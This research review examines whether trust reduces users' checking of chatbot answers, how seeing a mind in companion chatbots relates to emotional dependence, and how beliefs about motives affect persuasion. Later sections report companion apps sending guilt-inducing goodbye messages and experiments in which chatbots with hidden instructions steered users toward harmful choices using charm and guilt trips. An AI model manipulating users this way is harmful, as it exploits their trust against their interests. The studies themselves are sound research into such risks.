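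## Trust and the habit of checking answers

Users can check many of a chatbot's answers against a web page, a manual or what a colleague knows, and someone who always did this would catch many errors without understanding language models. Research on older kinds of automation suggests that the more people trust a system, the less they check it. If the same is true of chatbots, a mental model that inspires trust would lead people to miss mistakes they could have caught.

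### Why trust should reduce checking

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) traces this expectation to a 2004 paper by John Lee and Katrina See on trust in automation. The reasoning is that an operator who expects an alarm to sound whenever a machine fails has less reason to keep reading the gauges than one who doubts the alarm.

A user who weighed up each check would compare the effort it takes with its expected benefit:

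expected benefit = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × cost of acting on a wrong answer

Trust mainly affects how likely a user thinks an answer is to be wrong. Suppose a user expects one answer in 20 to be wrong, a search would reveal four errors in five, and acting on a wrong answer would waste an hour. Checking then saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes one minute but not if it takes five. A user who trusts the chatbot more and expects one wrong answer in 40 would save 1.2 minutes on average, and should make the same choices. Real users don't do this calculation, but it shows how trust could change the value of checking and still have little connection with how often people check.

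Pyae points out that one difference between chatbots and older systems is how much effort it takes to check their answers. In many settings that earlier researchers studied, people had no independent way to check a recommendation when they had to decide, whereas a chatbot user can open a search page in seconds.

### General trust and confidence in a particular task

Pyae asked 153 people, most of whom used chatbots daily, how much they agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers, and how much they agreed that they double-check its information before acting on it. About two thirds agreed that they double-check, and just over a third agreed that they trust the answers. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01 (95% interval −0.15 to 0.17), so a moderate or strong negative correlation is unlikely. One participant wrote that they usually trust the chatbot when they have given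 it all the necessary data, but always check its response. Pyae concludes that such people check answers as a routine, much like proofreading, whether or not they distrust the chatbot.

However, this result is sensitive to five participants who gave the same answer to all ten rating questions. Anyone who ticks "strongly agree" for every question reports both high trust and constant checking, which pushes the correlation upwards. Without these five people, the correlation was −0.12 (p = .14), with an interval from −0.28 to 0.04. That is still compatible with no link, but also with a weak version of the standard expectation.

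Pyae also used only one question to measure trust and one to measure checking. Answers to single questions are noisy, and noise weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust question × reliability of the checking question)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people. If it were 0.6 for both questions, a true correlation of −0.25 would appear as −0.15, at the edge of Pyae's interval. The sample was also young and technical, with 56% aged 18 to 24, 70% students, and about three quarters from computing or engineering. Such people may have learned to check things for reasons unrelated to trust.

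Checking may also raise trust. Someone who looks up 20 answers and finds them all correct has good reason to trust the next one. If distrust makes people check and finding correct answers makes them trust, the two effects could cancel out in a survey that questions everyone only once.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, asked about particular tasks and did find a negative link between confidence in AI and critical thinking. They surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. Participants described three occasions when they had used it, said whether they had thought critically each time, and rated their confidence in AI's ability to do the task from 1 to 5. They reported critical thinking in 59% of the 936 usable examples. Each extra point of confidence went with roughly half the odds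 of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69). For example, a person who reported it for 60% of tasks at one level of confidence would report it for about 43% at the next level up.

General trust in generative AI, by contrast, made no detectable difference (−0.01, p = .967). This helps to reconcile the two surveys, because Pyae measured general trust. A user might trust a chatbot in general but doubt its tax calculation, and that doubt would prompt a check. However, Lee and colleagues put both measures into the same statistical model, so their estimate covers only the effect of general trust beyond that of confidence in the AI on the specific task. General trust could still affect checking by raising that confidence.

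Task difficulty could explain part of the link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking, because people tend to be confident in AI on easy tasks, which also need less thought. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said critical thinking hadn't seemed relevant because the task was simple and ChatGPT could obviously do it. Lee and colleagues also defined critical thinking much more broadly than checking answers, including things like wording a prompt carefully or adjusting the tone of a reply. Only 114 of the 319 participants described comparing an answer with outside sources.

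### What people do

Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, which vary a lot with the question asked. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, of whom 14 said they always verify, 39 said they never do, and the rest fell in between. This survey asked about seven specific steps, such as looking for more information online, which may have made people less likely to overstate how much they check.

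Researchers have rarely measured checking directly. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies it classifies examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine skepticism. So when a new feature makes people rely less on wrong answers, researchers often have to guess whether people checked more.

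Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, recorded whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer and a button that opened a Google search. Three of the answers were wrong. A browser extension, which participants had agreed to install, logged the sites they visited. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites (not chatbots or AI summaries) for all six questions and 63 never did, so almost three quarters of participants did the same thing every time. Participants were no more likely to visit these sites when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

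People who trusted chatbots more did less of this checking, as the standard expectation predicts. The coefficient was −2.72 for each standard deviation increase in trust, which would mean about 93% lower odds of checking. This figure is misleadingly large because it describes the change for one person with everything else about them held constant, and most participants had such fixed habits that even a large change in their odds would barely alter what they did. Across the whole sample, a standard approximation gives odds slightly more than 50% lower, equivalent to a fall from checking 60% of questions to checking 40%.

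Participants rated their trust after the task, which is also a problem in Shaw and Nave's experiments. It is more serious here because the chatbot was wrong half the time, and the people who looked elsewhere had the best chance of finding that out. Their low trust could be a result of their checking. The study therefore supports the standard expectation less strongly than the coefficient suggests, but it is still the best evidence that trust and checking are linked.

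Visiting more of these websites did not make people more accurate, even when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict. One was about which non-primate animals first showed they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, but a later study of Asian elephants became more famous, and several sources wrongly call it the first. A participant who wanted to confirm the chatbot's wrong answer, elephants, could easily find a source that supported it. Yazan and colleagues think many people stopped as soon as one source agreed with the chatbot, although the extension logged only which pages they opened.

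Participants also rated their familiarity with seven AI-related items, as a measure of AI literacy. Those with higher ratings were not reliably more likely to check the chatbot's answers, but they were more likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing about AI may help people judge conflicting information without making them more likely to look for it.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. They used a language model to classify the message each user sent after an answer. Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of their replies to checkable claims or recommendations. A human reviewer agreed with the model on about nine in ten of the replies it put in these categories, but nobody measured how many such replies it missed.

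People may have checked some of the other 71.3% of answers elsewhere, which the logs don't record. The logs also contain no measure of trust, so they can't show whether trusting users ask fewer questions. Questioning was very uneven across conversations. In the top tenth of conversations with at least five relevant replies, users questioned about 70% of answers or more. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were almost three times as likely to be in that group as those that began with a writing task (14% against 5%).

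### Cost, stakes and recent errors

If people's beliefs about chatbots only partly explain whether they check answers, other factors, such as the effort required, may explain more. That effort depends partly on what the chatbot provides. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Their method of detecting appeals to authority was imperfect, and the records may lack links that users saw on screen. Even after a correction for false detections, there were about 16 appeals to authority for every answer with a web address. Such appeals may make an answer sound more reliable, but the user still has to find the evidence.

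Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make answers easier to check, such as links to sources, work more reliably than general warnings. This is plausible, but part of their evidence is the experiment by Kim and colleagues, in which most participants never clicked on a link. The links still reduced agreement with wrong answers, so they may have helped for some reason other than making checking easier.

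Checking answers is also harder for people who lack time or expertise. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 44 participants said they lacked time for critical thinking, including a sales representative who risked losing the job if they missed a daily quota. Another 58 described difficulty inspecting the answers, often because they didn't know enough about the subject. For each point higher that people rated their confidence in evaluating AI's output, their odds of reporting critical thinking were about 36% higher. This makes sense because checking an answer doesn't help much if you can't interpret what you find.

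Users also say they check more when the stakes are higher. In the same survey, 116 participants said they thought critically to avoid bad outcomes, while 55 said they hadn't because the task was trivial. One participant used ChatGPT to help write documents for a pharmacists' professional review, and double-checked them because a mistake might lead to suspension. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39% of users said an important or high-stakes subject motivates them to double-check.

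There is little experimental evidence that people scrutinise a chatbot's answers more on some subjects than on others. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject to test this. Warren and colleagues did vary it, in an experiment with 5,151 people who each saw one conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Participants were skeptical of the medical conversations whether or not the chatbot displayed its confidence or sources. But they only rated what they saw, so the experiment can't show whether they would have checked it.

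People don't always check AI answers, even when the stakes are high. Courts have punished lawyers for submitting documents with citations that AI had invented, and Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving such hallucinations by May 2026. We can't tell from the database how often lawyers fail to check, because it omits those who catch an invented citation in time.

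An organisation's name might also make checking seem unnecessary. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. Customers can reasonably expect an airline's chatbot to state the airline's rules correctly, and they can be misled without holding any false belief about language models. Blanchard and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish whether people scrutinise these chatbots less than other sources.

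Users who have just seen a chatbot make a mistake could temporarily think its answers are more likely to be wrong. Pyae cites earlier research in which people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it did better than humans. If chatbot users react the same way, whether they check an answer may depend more on recent errors than on their general opinion of chatbots.

The conversation logs give this idea only modest support. After disputing one answer, users disputed the next one 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting an answer. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation, three quarters of this difference remained, so most of it arose because some conversations contain many disputes throughout. The order of replies accounted for about 6 percentage points. Some of that may come from users repeating an objection the chatbot had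 failed to address, rather than becoming more careful.

### Teaching pupils to question answers

If checking is largely a habit, it may be possible to teach it directly. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) describe a two-hour workshop they ran for pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French middle school. It covered how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong, and it gave pupils a routine to practise. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it, judged the reply, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if necessary.

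Two days later, 116 pupils, of whom 76 had attended and 40 had not, solved six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Pupils didn't know that half of these prompts left out important information. They could use the suggested prompt or write their own, and then ask follow-up questions before writing a final answer.

| Measure | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
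| Used a suggested prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a complete suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a prompt that lacked information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average final score out of 20 | 11.38 | 10.29 |

The difference for complete prompts could easily be due to chance, so the workshop did not simply make pupils reject everything. The largest effect was on follow-up questions, which were about twice as common among pupils who attended the workshop. The improvement in scores was small (p = .040).

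Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability or motivation. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and 19 who did not finish all six problems. If weaker or less interested pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was.

Every pupil in the workshop learned both the facts and the routine, so the study can't separate their effects on behaviour. There are some hints that the routine was responsible. Pupils who attended were not reliably better at telling complete prompts from incomplete ones, but this ability predicted higher scores among them and did not reliably do so in the other group. The researchers suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on a problem once they had noticed it, though the difference between the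 groups in how well this ability predicted scores could be due to chance (p = .072). Pupils' own ratings of things like their trust in AI and its usefulness did not predict what they did, but the questionnaire had not been validated for their age group.

A better test would give some pupils only the facts, some only the routine and some both. Unlike general facts about language models, a routine gives people something to do whenever an answer arrives, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. The test would also need to teach pupils to compare answers with outside sources and measure whether they do, since Clerc and colleagues did neither. A follow-up question goes back to the same chatbot, and doing that was not enough to protect some of the participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

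## Seeing a mind in the chatbot and emotional dependence

Users can check a chatbot's factual claims online, but not whether it cares about them. Many people treat chatbots as if they had minds anyway, and several researchers think this helps explain why some users become emotionally dependent on them.

The proposed path to emotional dependence starts with loneliness or a wish for company, which gives people a motive to see the chatbot as a companion, so they attribute feelings to it. When they describe a bad day and it responds kindly, they feel understood, because the kindness seems to come from someone who has listened. They tell it more, and its replies become more personal. Eventually they turn to it before anyone else, and are distressed when they can't reach it.

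Studies support some of these steps individually. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) cites an experiment in which people attributed more mind to AI agents after being told that they themselves were the type to end up alone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion, a chatbot built for ongoing emotional relationships, temporarily relieved loneliness, mainly because users felt heard.

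However, a path can be weak even if each step is real. If loneliness affected dependence only through these four steps, the correlation between loneliness and dependence would be roughly the product of the correlations along the way. With a correlation of 0.5 at every step, which is high for psychology, that would be

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06

So loneliness could be almost useless for predicting who becomes dependent, even if the path is exactly right.

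Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, tested a similar path as a whole. They surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI about their mental model of their companion, their sense of having a relationship with it, how much they engaged with it and confided in it, and its effects on them, including attachment and psychological dependence. They had several measures of each, which they could combine into 840 different chains. Nearly all the chains were statistically significant, except those that included one measure of how people disclosed things.

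When Hwang and colleagues considered all of users' beliefs about the companion chatbot together, only perceived agency consistently predicted the sense of a relationship. Explanations of how seeing a mind in a chatbot leads to emotional dependence usually focus on its apparent feelings, but agency includes capacities such as memory. Users may therefore feel more of a relationship with a companion that seems to remember what they said last week than with one that seems to feel pain or joy.

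Almost every chain was significant, which is also a reason for caution. Someone who is fond of their companion will probably rate it highly on everything, including intelligence and safety, and this general fondness could make hundreds of chains significant. When Hwang and colleagues swapped the two middle steps, so that confiding came before the sense of a relationship, about half the chains stopped being significant. This gives some support to their original order, but the swap left beliefs at the start and dependence at the end, and everyone answered all the questions in one survey, so the study can't show whether the beliefs came first.

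### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on emotional dependence. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 American adults talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with hidden instructions to express feelings and reflect the user's emotions. They also randomly assigned each participant to talk about anything they liked, personal subjects such as what they were most grateful for, or non-personal subjects such as how historical events shaped technology.

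Participants rated five statements about dependence from 1 to 5, such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". The average after the first week was 1.45, so most people were near the bottom of the scale. At the end of the study, participants described how they saw the chatbot. Fang and colleagues included these perceptions in a statistical model with almost 50 variables, one of which was dependence after the first week. The table gives the coefficients most relevant to the proposed path.

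| Measure | Link with emotional dependence at the end | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot | 0.13 | Yes |
| Earlier use of companion chatbots | 0.12 | Yes |
| Self-rated AI literacy | 0.06 | Yes |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend | 0.04 | Yes |
| Believing that it shares one's emotions | 0.04 | Yes |
| Seeing it as conscious | 0.04 | No |
| Tendency to become attached to other people | 0.04 | No |
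| Loneliness at the start | 0.03 | No |
| Seeing it as human-like | −0.02 | No |

The size of these links depends on whether the researchers standardised participants' 1-to-7 ratings of trust, friendship and shared emotions before the analysis, which the paper does not make clear. If they didn't, a person who gave the highest rating for trust would score 0.78 points higher on dependence (6 × 0.13) than one who gave the lowest, slightly more than one standard deviation of dependence after the first week (0.73). The same comparison for friendship or shared emotions gives a difference of 0.24 points.

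If the ratings were standardised, the links are smaller. Trust one standard deviation higher would go with dependence 0.13 points higher, or about 0.18 standard deviations, and the figure for friendship or shared emotions would be about 0.05. Either way, dependence is modestly linked to trust and very weakly linked to believing that the chatbot shares one's emotions.

The model's estimates may be too low for these beliefs, because each estimate holds the other beliefs constant. People who see a chatbot as a friend probably also trust it and think it shares their emotions, so the beliefs account for some of the same dependence. However, the link between trust and dependence may partly result from the questions used to measure trust. Fang and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot's competence but also about emotional security and warmth, which are close to what they meant by dependence.

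Fang and colleagues measured these perceptions only once, at the end of the study, so the coefficients cannot show the direction of causation. They describe the results as hypotheses for later studies.

The random assignments are better evidence about cause, and they don't support the idea that human-likeness leads to dependence. If it did, people assigned the engaging voice should have become more dependent than text users, but they scored 0.11 points lower than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. That comparison slightly favors the voice, because the voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), and longer use went with more dependence. Another analysis, which used the ratings from every week, also gave no sign that the voice increased dependence. The difference there was only 0.05 points and could easily be due to chance.

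If confiding in a chatbot creates dependence, personal topics should also have increased it. But people given personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those who could talk about anything, and the difference was close to zero in the weekly analysis. Confiding may still matter for people who choose to do it when they are upset. Responding to a daily prompt about gratitude is a milder form of confiding, and the average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day.

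The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't use it to estimate how much dependence or loneliness came from using one. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed it.

### Three weeks with Replika

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a comparison without AI, play word games such as Wordle. Participants did this for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and 155 finished. On the first day, before learning their activity, they rated how much they wanted company, support and someone to talk to. They later rated how much Replika or the games had human qualities, including feelings, consciousness and the ability to plan.

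People's desire to connect predicted how human Replika seemed to them over the three weeks (a correlation of 0.40) but not how human the word games seemed (0.07). How people saw Replika can't have caused the desire, because the desire came first, but some other trait might have caused both. Loneliness did not predict how human Replika seemed (0.03). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that some lonely people don't want company because they have come to distrust others or have given up looking for it. The path would then start with wanting to connect, whether or not the person is lonely.

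People who saw Replika as more human also reported that it had a larger effect on their social interactions and relationships (0.52). Most of the reported effects were positive. By the third week, the correlation between seeing Replika as human and rating its effect as helpful was 0.71. In a mediation analysis, Guingrich and Graziano estimated that seeing Replika as human accounted for 57% of the link between wanting to connect and reporting a social effect.

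Part of this link may come from people who enjoyed Replika and rated everything about it favourably. Even in the word-game group, people who saw more human qualities in the games reported a larger social effect from them (0.33). Guingrich and Graziano also measured social health with questions that did not mention the chatbot, such as how people felt about their friendships, and found no significant link between this measure and seeing Replika as human.

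The groups also did not differ overall in social health or loneliness. The Replika group reported a stronger desire to connect after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

The trial had no questionnaire on emotional dependence. Its closest measure was a survey four weeks later, which asked whether participants had continued their activity. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had continued with Replika and 40 with the word games. Being paid to use a companion for three weeks evidently doesn't make most people dependent on it. But these participants had not sought out a companion, and people who do may be the ones at risk.

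### Changing what people believe beforehand

A more direct test is to change people's belief about the chatbot's mind and see whether they want its company more. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, cite earlier research in which simply describing an AI as autonomous or sentient changed how much mind people saw in it. In their own experiment, 46 people read a description of a Replika character called Jackie and then chatted with it for 15 minutes. Half read that Jackie thinks, reflects and has a deep mind and emotion. The others read that it draws on a database and simulates social functions without any mind or emotion.

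Afterwards, people rated Jackie's potential as a companion on connection, meaning a feeling of being in tune with each other, and on whether it could inspire or fulfil them. Those who had read the "minded" description rated it higher for connection (p = .04), but the descriptions made no clear difference to the other rating. Ratings were low in general, and even the "minded" group rated Jackie's potential for connection below the middle of the scale.

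This is only weak evidence that belief in a mind makes a chatbot seem a better companion, because the descriptions may not have changed that belief. When participants described Jackie in their own words, the two groups were equally likely to mention signs of a mind. Their ratings of Jackie's capacity to feel moved in the expected directions, but the difference could be due to chance.

Participants' prior beliefs were more informative. People who thought before the chat that AI can feel later saw more potential for connection with Jackie, while those who thought it can plan and reason were more likely to think it could inspire or fulfil them. However, people who like AI may simply give higher ratings both times. The experiment also does not show dependence, because thinking after 15 minutes that a chatbot could be good company is very different from needing it.

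### Whether using a chatbot creates the belief

Regular use could also make a chatbot seem more human. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) divided 149 people into two groups with a similar balance of gender, previous AI use and mental health conditions. For five weeks, 89 of them used ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day to discuss things like stress and relationships. The other 60 used AI as they normally would.

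The first group's ratings of attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points more than the second group's, and its ratings of AI's empathy rose by 26 points more. For example, if the second group's attachment stayed the same, someone in the first group who started at 2 out of 5 would end at about 2.7. So emotional conversations seem to make people more attached to a chatbot and more likely to see it as empathetic. But Guingrich and Graziano note in their review of this study that dependence did not increase significantly, which suggests people can become fond of a chatbot without becoming dependent on it.

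The instructions may have exaggerated the increases. One suggested activity was to try to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so participants could easily guess what the researchers were interested in. The groups also answered slightly different questions, since the first rated the chatbot they had been using and the second rated AI in general.

Using a chatbot does not always have this effect. Guingrich and Graziano describe a 2021 study in which 118 people had seven short conversations with an older chatbot, Mitsuku, over three weeks. Over time, they liked it less and told it less about themselves, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Mitsuku was much less capable than current chatbots, so people may have grown tired of its replies. The beliefs people form about a chatbot probably depend on how well it converses.

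Hwang and colleagues found signs of effects in both directions in a second study. They asked 110 of their companion users to chat once a week for four weeks with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. People who saw more mind in their own companion also saw more in the new chatbot, so they seem to have brought their mental model with them. At first they viewed the new chatbot differently from their companion, but their views of the two became more similar from the third week. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, people who had used companion chatbots before also became more dependent on ChatGPT.

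Belief and use may reinforce each other. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to mirror the emotional tone of a user's messages. Someone who writes to a chatbot as a friend will therefore tend to get friendlier replies, which make it easier to believe that the chatbot cares. Someone who treats it as a search tool gets brisk answers and has little reason to think it cares.

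To find out which comes first, researchers would need to measure belief and dependence repeatedly in the same people. They could then test whether seeing more mind in a chatbot one week predicts greater dependence the next, and whether the reverse holds. Fang and colleagues measured dependence every week but perceptions only at the end, while Guingrich and Graziano measured perceptions three times but not dependence. Chandra and colleagues collected weekly ratings of both, but 89 active users is a small sample for separating the two effects.

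### Loneliness and attachment style

Belief and dependence might also have no effect on each other. People who worry a great deal about being abandoned, or who have nobody reliable to turn to, might be quicker both to see a mind in a chatbot and to need it. De Freitas notes that people are more likely to become attached to things such as objects or celebrities when those close to them don't consistently provide security.

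A shared cause of this kind could easily produce links as small as those in the studies. If a trait correlated at 0.4 with both seeing a mind in the chatbot and dependence, the two would correlate at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, even if neither affected the other.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Neither loneliness nor a general tendency to become attached clearly predicted dependence in Fang and colleagues' model. Guingrich and Graziano grouped people by loneliness, self-esteem, neuroticism, social health and mental health conditions. The more vulnerable group did not report larger social effects from Replika.

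But these results don't rule it out. Fang and colleagues' model controls for dependence after the first week and for what people thought of the chatbot. If lonely people became dependent within days, or because they saw the chatbot as a friend, the model would remove that part of the effect. Their attachment score also combined fear of abandonment, confidence in other people and comfort with closeness. Guingrich and Graziano cite a 2016 study in which anxiety about relationships predicted seeing human qualities in things better than loneliness did, and a combined score could hide the effect of that anxiety.

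The desire to connect is the best candidate for a shared cause, since it predicted how human Replika seemed. That trial's results don't cover emotional dependence, so it is unclear whether the desire also predicts dependence.

### Becoming attached to something known to be a machine

People may not need to believe that a chatbot has a mind to become attached to it. Viewers have long formed one-sided relationships with television presenters, and even with characters they know are fictional. Hwang and colleagues also describe classic experiments in which people were polite to computers without thinking of them as human. On this view, a chatbot's kind words trigger the same habits as a person's would, even if the user doesn't believe the chatbot has a mind.

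One result from Fang and colleagues' study fits this view. Participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender reported more dependence (0.16), and it seems unlikely that many of them thought ChatGPT was a man or a woman. This suggests that people can respond to a social cue they know to be artificial, but the finding was exploratory and needs repeating.

Knowing about AI did not obviously protect people either. In the same study, participants who rated their own AI literacy more highly were slightly more dependent. Because they rated themselves, this doesn't show that understanding language models has no effect. But if many attached users already know they are talking to a machine, they would learn nothing new from reminders that a chatbot is not human.

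Users can become strongly attached to companion chatbots. In a survey De Freitas reports, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that some users described grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate shut down.

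Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. They found signs of excessive emotional reliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, in 63% of the conversations, and visible harm in 11%. They argue that such reliance is separate from seeing the chatbot as a partner or friend. One user may use the chatbot every night to calm down but think of it much like a breathing exercise, while another may enjoy it as a friend and happily go a week without it.

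"Dependence" can also mean something that has little to do with emotion. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 290 Americans aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. These 74 did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires, including items from the two that Fang and colleagues had used. The young adults mostly took dependence to mean using a chatbot constantly, saving effort and handing over tasks. Seeing a mind in the chatbot would not obviously lead to this kind of dependence, so a study that only asks people whether they are dependent could miss a real link between that belief and emotional need.

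Belief in a chatbot's feelings may matter more when the chatbot seems to need the user. De Freitas argues that companions can engage people's urge to give care as well as their wish to receive it. He cites an audit in which several companion apps answered users' goodbyes with guilt-inducing messages, such as a claim that the companion existed only for the user. People can take comfort from something they know is a machine, but they have much less reason to feel guilty about leaving it unless they think, at some level, that it can be hurt. De Freitas proposes measuring the two motives separately. Researchers could then test whether seeing a mind in a chatbot predicts guilt about leaving it better than it predicts seeking comfort from it.

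## Beliefs about a chatbot's motives and susceptibility to persuasion

A companion app's guilt-inducing reply to a goodbye may have less effect on a user who sees it as a way to keep people on the app. In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed a general theory of this effect, the persuasion knowledge model. They argued that people learn over their lives who tries to influence them, why, and with what tactics, and that recognising a tactic changes what it means to them. For example, a customer will give less weight to a shop assistant's praise for a coat if they think it is part of the sale than if they think it is an honest opinion.

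Friestad and Wright did not claim that people resist every persuasion attempt they recognise. A customer who wants a coat may listen to a sales pitch for useful information. Friestad and Wright also distinguished knowledge of persuasion from knowledge of the subject and of the persuader. Someone who knows nothing about coats can still be wary of a sales assistant who earns commission.

If the model holds for chatbots, users who realise that an answer may serve someone else's aims should be harder to manipulate. But it is less obvious whose aims they should consider when the persuader is software that someone else set up.

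### Whose aims?

People know that a billboard or a used-car salesman is there to sell them something, and they can walk away. In *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, Lachman (2026) contrasts this with a chatbot, whose sales pitch can be invisible and sound like a friend's advice.

A user might believe that a chatbot is neutral, that it has its own aims, or that an operator has given it aims. Users who think it is neutral have no reason to look for persuasion tactics. Those who think it has its own aims may be suspicious, but they will probably judge its motives as they would a person's, so a warm manner could reassure them. Those who think an operator has given it aims can use what they know about companies to ask who pays for the chatbot and whether an answer benefits that company. They would learn very little about its aims from a warm manner.

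The belief about the operator usually fits the technology best, because companies can put hidden instructions in a system prompt and sell space in the conversation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that conversational search services are testing sponsored follow-up questions as advertisements.

An accurate lesson about language models could even make people less careful. Someone who learns that a chatbot doesn't want anything may conclude that nobody wants anything from them, although the company that runs it might want them to buy a subscription. A study that measures only whether people think a chatbot means well would not detect this mistake.

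### Describing a chatbot as caring or manipulative

MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. They asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. They first told each participant, at random, that the chatbot cared about their well-being, had no motives, or was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half used a version of ELIZA. The descriptions had no effect on how either chatbot worked.

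Of those who read the caring description, 88% believed it, compared with 79% for the neutral description and 44% for the malicious one. Liu suggests that the malicious description led people to form their own opinion instead of accepting it. That would have been sensible, since neither chatbot was meant to deceive them.

The caring description also led people to rate the chatbot's mental health advice higher. The malicious description is a weaker test of suspicion's effect, because more than half of the people who read it didn't believe it. If believing the chatbot had bad motives lowered a person's rating by one point, and the description had no other effect, the group's average would fall by only 0.44 points.

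The descriptions also changed the conversations. People who believed the chatbot cared wrote to it more positively, which made its replies more positive. Those who believed it was manipulative wrote more negatively and got more negative replies. Both patterns grew stronger during the conversation. The descriptions had larger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the feedback probably depends on how well a chatbot can respond to a user's tone.

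A belief about a chatbot's motives can therefore produce evidence that supports it. This makes it harder to detect manipulation from a chatbot's manner, because an operator who wants to exploit users can also give them a friendly chatbot.

The experiment can't show whether suspicion protects people from manipulation, because the chatbot didn't try to manipulate participants. The descriptions were also about the chatbot's own motives, and participants might have reacted differently if they had been told that a company had instructed it to sell them something.

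### Chatbots with hidden aims

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave people chatbots with hidden aims. In their randomised experiment, 233 people considered three imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems, such as conflicts with other people. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

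Participants rated the options before and after discussing them with a chatbot. One version was meant to help them, another had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option, and a third had a hidden aim and psychological tactics to use, such as charm and guilt trips.

| Outcome | Helpful chatbot | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
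| Money: switched to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Emotions: mentioned signs of a hidden motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

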